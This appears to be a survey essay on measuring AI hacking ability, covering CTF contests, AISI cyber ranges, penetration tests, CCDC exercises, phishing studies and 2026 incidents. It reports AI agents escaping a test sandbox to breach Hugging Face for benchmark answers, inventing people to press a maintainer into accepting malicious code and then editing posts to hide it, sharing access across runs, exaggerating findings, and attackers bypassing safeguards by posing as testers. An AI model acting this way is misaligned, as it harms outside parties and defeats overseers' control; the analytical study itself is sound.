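DEF CON's 2026 qualifier allowed AI as long as people led the work. UFSCar CloudLabs' *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes how a Brazilian team of about 73 people, which came 28th of 686, worked with AI under this rule. In one challenge, the team had to reconstruct a web server's response from photographs of paper strips. A member thought of using a checksum to narrow down the missing characters, but the method required the exact second the server had replied. An AI agent worked out the time from other timestamps, and the team got the flag. In another challenge, an agent found a neat but incorrect pattern in a radio signal, and the team did not solve the challenge during the event. Nobody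 could divide the team's 20 solutions into a human score and an AI score.

Companies can benefit from the ambiguity about how much AI agents contribute to a team's win. ThreatCluster's *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (2026), which summarises a company announcement, reports that AUTOCRYPT's team won a car-hacking contest against 83 teams in August 2026. The team completed every challenge in 25 of the contest's 50 hours with help from multiple AI agents. Its people were already very good, having come third the year before, so the win doesn't show how much the agents added.

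Competitions for beginners have the same problem. Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab runs PicoCTF, where Claude reached the top 3% in 2025. CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* concludes that the 2026 results changed more than ordinary variation between years could explain, and that AI help was the most plausible main cause. Some entrants gave agents direct access to the competition's systems, and the agents submitted wrong flags faster than anyone could type. An AI that came 297th at PicoCTF now would be ranked partly against people using AI.

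Some organisers are trying to bring back competition between humans. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans generative AI entirely, including autocomplete, because the best way to compete had become improving one's agents. According to EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts it, LakeCTF's final brings 80 people together in person, which makes cheating easier to notice. UMassCTF's *“Old Fashioned” Division* offers a separate category to people who don't want to use agents. Bans are much harder to enforce online. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie, the lead challenge designer of another competition, describes writing puzzles that a model would understand at once but a good human player would need time to work out. Many teams solved one within about ten minutes, but the organisers didn't disqualify anyone on that evidence alone.

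This makes it hard for researchers to choose challenges. Those from before 2025 have solve times that mostly reflect human work, but their solutions are online, so models may have learned them in training or can look them up. New challenges are a fair test for a model, but the human solve times may include AI help.

One solution is to record how teams work. In Xi and colleagues' competition, teams must submit conversation logs or a record of what their agent did, and they get no points for a flag that appears without explanation. These records show what the AI contributed in teams that admit to using it, but they can't prove that someone worked without it. To get an unaided baseline, researchers would probably have to pay skilled people to solve new challenges under supervision, and the competition would then no longer be open or cheap.

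## Attack and defence exercises on live networks

A CTF challenge stays the same while a team works on it, and nobody tries to throw the team out. Breaking into an organisation means finding a way through many connected machines, perhaps while staff watch for intruders. Exercises on whole networks test more of that work. In these exercises, the attackers are called the red team and the defenders the blue team. Some exercises used to test AI have no blue team, while in others the AI spends two days fighting people who keep changing tactics.

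### Simulated networks with nobody on guard

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks and defence. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute moved beyond capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). Most CTFs ran only on Linux, used a handful of machines that could all reach one another, and contained few false leads. Finding the hidden string that solves a CTF also doesn't show that an attacker could cause real-world effects. Ghanem suspected that few suitable ranges existed because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

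AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score.

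The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved both ranges a month later. The newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance.

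AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak route planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it.

| Range | Reported | Model | Complete solutions |
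|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
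| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate above about 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive because, as AISI notes, more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, and the newer one was cheaper per solution because it was faster. The five hours in the headline refers to its best run, which cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the network, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, attacking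 a network and building one are different tasks. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken.

AISI was most struck by the way the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. This makes it unlikely that the models were only repeating known solutions.

### Conditions at Zero Energy

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but those safeguards would apply to someone using the public version. OpenAI also tightened them before it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

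The range had automated security controls but no staff monitoring it or responding to attacks. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Its size could make an attack harder, because a smaller network has fewer ways in, or easier, because it takes less time to explore. The models had no internet access.

AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as attackers who were already inside. The chance of a successful intrusion is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over from there:

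P(success) = P(getting in) × P(taking over, once inside)

The 12 successes are evidence about the second factor only. If a model could get into one such company in ten and always took over afterwards, its overall success rate would be 10%, despite a perfect score on the range. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and one inside, so that AISI can estimate the two factors separately.

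The mistake also matters for OpenAI's risk rating. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, and AISI says the results support that rating. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. An attack that starts inside the network is weaker evidence of this than one that starts outside.

However, Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold or a larger budget might have produced faster solutions, and a model that solves a range every time may be able to solve much harder ones.

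### How much the missing defenders matter

An attacker on an unguarded range can try something noisy, fail and try again. In its April report, AISI noted that its ranges did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, and each step has a 2% chance of alerting a defender, who then ends the attack. An attacker who always succeeds on the unguarded network would finish 0.98^30 of its attacks, or about 55%. If the chance of an alert were 10% per step, it would finish only 4%. Attackers with the same perfect score on an unguarded network could therefore get very different results on a guarded one. A model that spends 15 hours testing hypotheses may take many more than 30 steps.

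Ghanem said in early 2025 that the ability to avoid a monitoring system was probably the first thing to check. There is some evidence that this ability has improved more slowly than other hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on several types of challenge. Average success rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws and from 94% to 100% in simulated attacks on networks, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy every time it finished a run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zero Energy is an unguarded range, so the improvement that let GPT-6 Astra solve it may have done little to help the model stay hidden on a guarded network.

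Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI's result, but the two organisations tested different systems, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but a network that also had a security team and no easy way in would be harder to attack.

Automated defences can also make a large difference. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a post on Alias Robotics' company blog, describes tests in which an automated defender changed a network's settings during an attack. The attackers' success rates fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the network. The company sells security products, and its defender was a program, so the result is only tentative evidence about human teams.

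Human defenders don't always notice an attack, however. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which human red teams from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gained control of central parts of two organisations' networks. One security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the other detected nothing. For an organisation like the second, an unguarded range might be a fairly realistic test.

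### Professionals and AI on a university network

A simulated network contains only what its designers thought to include. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers hired ten security professionals for $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws. Several AI agents did the same task, including ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had built for the study, in which a supervising model assigns work to other agents and a separate component checks their findings before submission. The people and the agents each had a student-level account and the same type of computer.

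This was a parallel race, so someone had to decide how much each discovery was worth. Every flaw earned between 1 point and 8 for its severity, plus points for technical difficulty:

difficulty points if exploited = D + E

difficulty points if only confirmed = D − 0.2 × E

D is how hard the flaw was to detect and E is how hard it was to exploit. If D is 4 and E is 5, a contestant who exploits the flaw gets 9 points, and one who only confirms that it exists gets 3. The formula is designed to reward difficult work. Ordinary penetration testing focuses more on easy flaws, because criminals are likely to find those first.

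| Rank of 15 | Contestant | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
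| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The best version of ARTEMIS came second, and its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would still come second on severity points alone, and third on difficulty points or the number of valid findings. But it led the next professional by 5.2 points, less than one critical flaw was worth. With a single run of each version and ten professionals, the study was too small for reliable statistical tests. The winner had also studied the network from outside before the official start.

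The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 an hour that the researchers give for a professional. A different version, which cost $18 an hour, came seventh, ahead of five of the ten professionals. The two are easy to confuse because second place and the $18 price appear close together in the study's summary. Both versions used several agents at once, 2.8 on average and up to eight, so ten hours of running time included about 28 hours of agents' work.

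False positives reduce the saving. Only 2 of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with 2 of 11 from the better version of ARTEMIS and 5 of 11 from the cheaper one. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system that had sent it back to the login page. A client has to pay someone to check such reports, while a criminal can try another attack.

ARTEMIS works through text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a system that people normally operate through a browser, but ARTEMIS missed it. Using text commands helped with an older server that modern browsers could not open. The professionals gave up on that server, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

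Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once. It apparently struggled mainly to notice where a flaw might be, since it could usually do the rest.

The scaffold made a large difference even with the same model. GPT-5 came seventh when run in the ARTEMIS scaffold and last in CyAgent, although it had done about equally well in both on capture-the-flag challenges. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, scored zero because they refused the task. Their models worked without refusals inside ARTEMIS, so those zeros don't measure ability.

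The university had intrusion detection and other defences, but its IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. This applied to people and agents alike, but if the agents set off more alarms, a normal defence would have stopped them more often, and the ranking would overstate the AI's ability. The contestants also had only four days of access, whereas most professional tests last one or two weeks. People may gain more than agents from extra time, as they did in RE-Bench. The models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

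### Simulated phishing

Many intrusions begin with phishing messages, which trick someone into opening a link or giving away a password. The AISI ranges skip this stage. Ghanem said the institute's cyber team had cut back on phishing experiments because it already had good evidence of the danger, and had put its effort into less familiar risks.

In one such experiment, from 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 people. The link was clicked by 12% of the group that received generic phishing emails, 54% of those who received emails by human experts, 54% of those who received emails that an AI had researched and written by itself, and 56% of those who received AI emails that a person had checked. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of more than 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts.

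Hoxhunt, a company that sells anti-phishing training, has compared AI with its own human red team on a much larger scale, using simulated attacks on its customers' employees. By its figures, the AI's emails were 31% less effective than the red team's in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024 and 24% more effective in March 2025. The company profits from concern about AI phishing, but its test has an advantage over the persuasion experiments because employees were free to ignore the emails, whereas the paid participants in those experiments had to listen.

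Whether a human or an AI writes the better phishing email may matter little to an attacker who needs only one victim. Suppose 2% of employees fall for the human's email and 2.5% for the AI's, and the attacker writes to 200 people at one company. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one falls for it is 98% with the human's email and 99% with the AI's. The attacker gains more from having an AI research and write 200 personal messages, which a human expert wouldn't have time to do. These tests mostly leave out how the company responds after one employee reports the message.

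### Claude as a blue team

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), an annual contest in the United States, student "blue teams" keep a network's services running while a professional red team attacks them. Each blue team competes directly against its attackers and indirectly against the other blue teams. Anthropic has entered Claude as a blue team at three levels of the competition.

| Event | Length | Claude's rank | Differences in conditions |
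|---|---|---|---|
| Western regional qualifier, February 2025 | 8 hours | 10th of 28 | Weaker attacks on Claude; Claude had an outdated tool |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 16 hours over two days | 6th of 9 | Claude had no physical devices to defend |
| National final, April 2026 | Two days | 7th of 11 | Up to 32 agents against eight students per team |

Claude ranked lower after the first event, but against stronger opponents. Every student team at the 2026 national final had won its regional contest, so Claude finished ahead of four regional champions there. A year earlier, it had finished ahead of only three teams at a regional event.

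The rank at the qualifier is the least reliable of the three, because two problems probably affected it in opposite directions and it is unclear which had the larger effect. Anthropic says the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the students, which probably improved Claude's result. Anthropic's researchers had also accidentally given Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands, which probably made the result worse.

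At the regional event, Claude had better tools, and separate copies of it handled tasks such as strengthening the network and responding to incidents. It kept its services running through some attacks that did more damage to the students' services. But the students also had to protect security cameras and other physical equipment that the organisers couldn't reproduce for Claude.

Claude also failed in ways that a student would not. One server played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged on. Its fish, drawn in text characters, filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can handle at once. Claude's software then summarised the text and passed the summary to a fresh copy, but the goal of logging on was lost, and Claude never got in. During a qualifying round, after hours of such summaries, Claude stopped working on the defence and wrote quasi-philosophical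 reflections instead.

The aquarium exposed a weakness by accident, but a red team that discovered such a weakness could exploit it repeatedly, as Pelrine did with KataGo's. The aquarium filled the context window as soon as Claude logged on, so even a short test could have revealed that problem. A short test might have missed the philosophical reflections, which began only after Claude had been working for a long time. Both failures date from early 2025, and newer models can handle much longer tasks.

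### The 2026 national final

By the 2026 final, the attackers were using AI as well. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how two security veterans, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked Anthropic's team. They relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and sometimes went out for food while it kept working. Claude was therefore largely defending a network against other copies of Claude, which experts were supervising. It finished seventh against attackers with AI help, which is probably more useful to know about future attacks but isn't a clean result for AI against people.

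The rank also depends on how strong each team's attackers were. Qweary (2026), a member of the red team, writes in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that about 30 attackers took part and each blue team faced between two and four of them. Claude faced two, the minimum, but they may have been among the best, so the number alone doesn't show that Claude had an easier contest.

One attack allows a more direct comparison, because the red team planted the same malicious software on every blue team's network. One student team found and removed it before the red team activated it. By Qweary's account, only that team's services stayed up, which implies that Claude's team and the other nine student teams had not dealt with the software in time. The student team that removed it finished one place ahead of Claude.

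Anthropic's team could run up to four agents for every student on a human team, but this did not make up for the difference in skill, and six student teams still did better. Eight agents might have done better or worse, since more agents can do more work in parallel but also have more opportunities to interfere with one another.

### AI attackers against human defenders

The final also put AI attackers, always under human direction, against live human defenders. Qweary, who was in their first year of red-team work, ran a group of AI agents called Swarnam against the student team that came sixth. Halfway through the first day there was too much work for one copy of Swarnam, so Qweary started a second. The attackers gained extensive access, stole data from the simulated company and repeatedly shut down its services. The students kept restoring the services and on the second day built defences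 strong enough to frustrate several experienced attackers, a back-and-forth that Zero Energy lacked.

Qweary had three human teammates, so nobody can separate Swarnam's contribution from theirs. An organiser could measure it by randomly choosing which attackers may use AI and comparing the results of the blue teams they attack. CCDC would suit this experiment because many teams defend at the same time. But the groups would be small, and attackers differ greatly in skill.

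The agents still needed supervision. One installed malicious software on the computer of its operator, the security engineer Dan Borges, apparently to learn what the software did. Borges called this "Absolutely the worst idea I have ever heard". Cowen told the reporter that the agents were only as good as the people using them, but another agent, unsupervised while he was out buying lunch, broke into a newly prepared machine and shared the access with other agents.

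Safeguards also held the attackers back. Agents often refused to touch the simulated controls of a water treatment plant, and Anthropic temporarily flagged Qweary's account for breaking its terms of service. The exercise may therefore underestimate what the same models could do for an attacker who had bypassed the safeguards. At Zero Energy, the safeguards were off, but there were no defenders. A test with the safeguards off and a live blue team would be closer to the attack that people worry about most.

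## AI against real defenders and targets outside the tests

AI systems have also attacked organisations that had not agreed to take part in any exercise. Security tests should forecast these attacks. A test's predictive validity is how well its score forecasts the real outcome it stands for. Scores on a cyber range matter much less if models with perfect scores never break into a defended company's network, or if models with poor scores do.

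### What the public record leaves out

Suppose criminals launch 1,000 attacks with AI agents, and 50 succeed. Victims notice and report 20 of the successes but only 10 of the 950 failures, because blocked attempts rarely seem worth reporting. The public record then contains 30 attacks with a success rate of 67%, although the true rate is 5%.

Many successful attacks also go unnoticed. In 2026, Claude models taking security tests broke into the systems of three real organisations, none of which detected it, according to The Deep View. Anthropic discovered the breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts, a review it began only after learning of a similar breach by OpenAI's models. Undetected breaches by criminal gangs are harder to find because outsiders can't review the gangs' transcripts.

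A larger sample can still leave out the same cases. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. About two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample excludes anyone who avoided detection or used another company's model, and the figure measures what people used the AI for, not whether their attacks worked.

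It is also hard to tell how much people helped the AI. A victim can see the commands that reach its network but not whether a person or an AI chose them, and an AI developer can see only the prompts sent to its own model.

Most of the detailed accounts come from companies with something to gain or lose. A developer may want to play down a failure, show that its models are powerful, or sell them to defenders. Admissions that embarrass the company are therefore the most believable parts.

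### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations in several countries. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means four or five, the attackers breached about 15% of their targets. Anthropic says little about the defenders, so the other organisations may have repelled the attack, or the attackers may not have finished with them when Anthropic closed the accounts.

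Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. These figures measure effort rather than importance. People chose the targets, built the software that coordinated the copies of Claude, and got past its safeguards by posing as legitimate security testers. They also decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack and which data to take.

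Claude often exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its output. Lin and colleagues saw the same weakness in their test on a university network.

In spring 2025, Claude placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition aimed at secondary-school students and scored zero in one for experts. A few months later, attackers used Claude to get into government agencies. Anthropic doesn't say which model they used, so the comparison is only between models of roughly the same generation. The expert result may have been a poor guide to the campaign, because expert competitions test whether an AI can solve unusually hard problems, which the attackers may not have needed. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, and they could try many organisations and keep the ones that proved easy.

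The account also rests largely on Anthropic's word, because it names no victims and includes no technical traces that outsiders could check.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. None of the report's hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, so criminals were doing serious damage with weaker ones. Testing the strongest model shows what may become possible, but experienced criminals can already do a lot with models that fail the same test.

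### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone directing them to. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems based on real software flaws. The models got out of their isolated test environment and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they broke in on 11 July and reached the database containing the solutions.

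OpenAI later reported that the agents had gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype took part, and the prototype did most of the work. OpenAI had reduced both models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

Hugging Face's defenders also used AI. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. Staff shut out the intruding agents on 13 July and used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. Safeguards had not slowed the attackers, but they delayed the defenders' analysis until staff switched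 to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that they ran on the company's own computers.

The case is unusually well documented because both sides published accounts. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. If the attackers had been criminals, Hugging Face might never have learned which models they used or whether people were giving the orders.

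OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. An alert on 27 June had already led OpenAI staff to discover unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym evaluation, but they decided it didn't need to stop.

The number of victims depends on how one counts. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal, a cloud computing company, said the agents had exploited a flaw in a customer's code and that its own platform "was not compromised in any way". These events could be counted as a single incident or as five or more.

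OpenAI notes that AISI had already found GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to carry out long attacks on simulated networks, and concludes that this ability carries over to real systems. The conclusion seems right for the two models together, but the incident can't show what Sol would have done alone. The prototype had no public test results to compare with the incident.

In results that AISI published after the incident, Sol never solved the Zero Energy network, which had no defenders. Yet it had helped break into Hugging Face, a real company that had them. Sol had a stronger partner in that attack, and many agents took part. Agents in separate test runs left messages for one another and shared what they found, so a discovery by one could help all the others. A score based on separate runs of one model doesn't measure the effect of this sharing.

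Hugging Face caught the agents within about two days. This fits Irregular's finding that Sol was much worse at avoiding detection than at attacking networks, though one intrusion is weak evidence.

### AISI's agents and the suspicious maintainer

The same month, AISI had an incident of its own while running 122 attempts at a hacking challenge with seven models. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the attempts, agents took unrequested actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

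In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

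Sol misbehaved in 1 of its 35 runs, and Mythos 5 in 9 of its 43 (21%). These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI is also unsure when the agent knew it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test.

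Mythos's technical skill was already known. In AISI's earlier tests, Mythos Preview had taken over whole simulated networks, and in Anthropic's own testing Mythos produced a working attack at the first attempt in more than 83% of cases, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. But those tests measured how well a model attacks when told to, so they couldn't show whether it would start deceiving strangers without instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the company's own incidents that summer partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which concerns behaviour more than skill.

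The failed deception is harder to compare with earlier results. AI had out-persuaded champion debaters in experiments, but the listeners were paid participants with little reason to be suspicious, whereas a maintainer's job includes distrusting code from strangers. Those experiments also used other models, so it is unknown whether Mythos 5 did better or worse than its results in a persuasion contest would have predicted.

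### Cathedral and Anthropic

Anthropic was a target in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems. The agents got in through other companies' business software and reached salary details, meeting records and staff messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026).

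Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It also said that Cathedral's researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. The 12 hours therefore cover only the successful approach. Publishing only the fastest success can make an attacker look much more capable than it is.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the agents' activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the Washington Post's coverage. The agents did not reach the code or weights of Anthropic's models.

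The two companies disagree about what this means. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, called it a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic, which has a reputation to protect, said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had not fully disclosed what it did. Alex Stamos, a security executive with less at stake than either company, read Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's request. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem, that outside software causes the same difficulty for many companies, and that Anthropic could have managed it better.

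This case is hard to compare with earlier test results because the public accounts don't make clear which model ran the agents or how much the researchers did themselves, such as deciding to try the outside software. Human attackers might have found the same way in, since human red teams regularly get into well-known organisations.

### Bug bounties and the flood of reports

Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report security flaws. Bug bounties provide more regular data than incidents because people submit reports all year and someone checks each one. The flaws are in real products, but the owner has given permission and usually isn't trying to remove the searcher.

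The best-known AI result is from 2025, when XBOW, a company that sells an automated penetration tester, reached first place on the US leaderboard of the bug bounty platform HackerOne. Its staff reviewed the AI's reports before submitting them. The leaderboard awards points for valid reports and deducts them for invalid ones, so many minor findings can outscore a few serious ones. For example, an AI with 300 valid reports worth 10 points each would lead a person with 20 reports worth 50 points each by 3,000 points to 1,000, though the person's findings may matter more and may have earned more money. First place shows that an AI can find many real flaws that companies want to know about, but not that it is the best hacker in the country or could break into a company that is watching for it.

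In an interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague says that AI is good at finding familiar flaws in large numbers but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. HackerOne's business depends on human researchers, so Sprague has a reason to emphasise their value, but the agents that Bouchari and colleagues tested on hacking challenges also often missed flaws of this kind. Zorz also reports that payments to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. This rise doesn't show that people are keeping up with AI, because many of them now use it.

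The largest published sample for measuring the rate of invalid reports comes from Anthropic's own search for flaws in open-source software, which isn't a bug bounty. By 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%, according to Anthropic (2026). The other 5.8% were invalid, a far lower rate than that of the AI agents in the university test, though the tasks were different and the models newer.

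The 94.2% probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are. The firms gave priority to the flaws that looked most serious, so the confirmation rate may be lower among the other 31,590. "Confirmed" also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws too minor to fix. Anthropic lowered some of its totals in November after finding many duplicates among its reports, according to its *About this dashboard*.

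Software maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 12%. Fixes take time, so this figure will rise. Meanwhile, an attacker with a similar model could find some of the same flaws, and would need only one unfixed flaw.

### Fraud and influence operations

Measurements of fraud and political manipulation are rarer, because victims may not know they were dealing with an AI. Developers can sometimes count the conversations or articles their models produced. Anthropic gives figures for several operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026.

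| Operation | Size | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Network of dating apps | More than 4,700 AI personas on over 20 apps | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Fake local news sites | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Little visible response from real readers |
| Election platform in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake social media accounts | No evidence that it reached real communities |
| Writers for Russian state media | Articles and scripts for existing outlets | From about 2,000 views of one post to a television broadcast |

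The dating apps charged customers to keep chatting and told them that everyone there was human. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or up to 94 per customer. The Turing tests had suggested that this deception could work, since well-prompted models had passed for human with people who knew they might be talking to a machine. Those tests mostly used other companies' models, so the comparison is only general.

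The operators still needed to hire one real person for every three AI personas to make video calls and follow customers on social media, which convinced customers that the apps were genuine. A text-only Turing test leaves out these checks. The app's software also tracked which customers had become suspicious, so the deception didn't always work. The 25,000 people reached were not necessarily all defrauded, and Anthropic doesn't say how many customers realized they were being deceived or how much money they lost.

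The influence operations produced a lot of text but, with one exception in the table, found few readers. The exception was the writers for Russian state media, who already had outlets with an audience. The operators of the Malaysian platform recorded millions of views on their own dashboard, but they sold artificial views, and Anthropic couldn't verify the numbers. The small audiences fit the objection that persuasion experiments pay people to listen, while a real campaign has to win their attention first. They don't show whether AI would persuade people who did pay attention, because most of these operations published articles and posts instead of holding conversations. Anthropic also says it stopped the fake news network early, which may partly explain that network's small audience.

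Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical misuse, so they aren't evidence of how common AI fraud is or how much it costs. Figures from companies that sell protection have different weaknesses. Hoxhunt's phishing figures, for example, came from simulated attacks in which nobody lost any money. A security company that counts real scam messages usually has to guess which ones an AI wrote, and it profits from a high estimate.

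## Whether contests predict dangerous capability better than knowledge benchmarks

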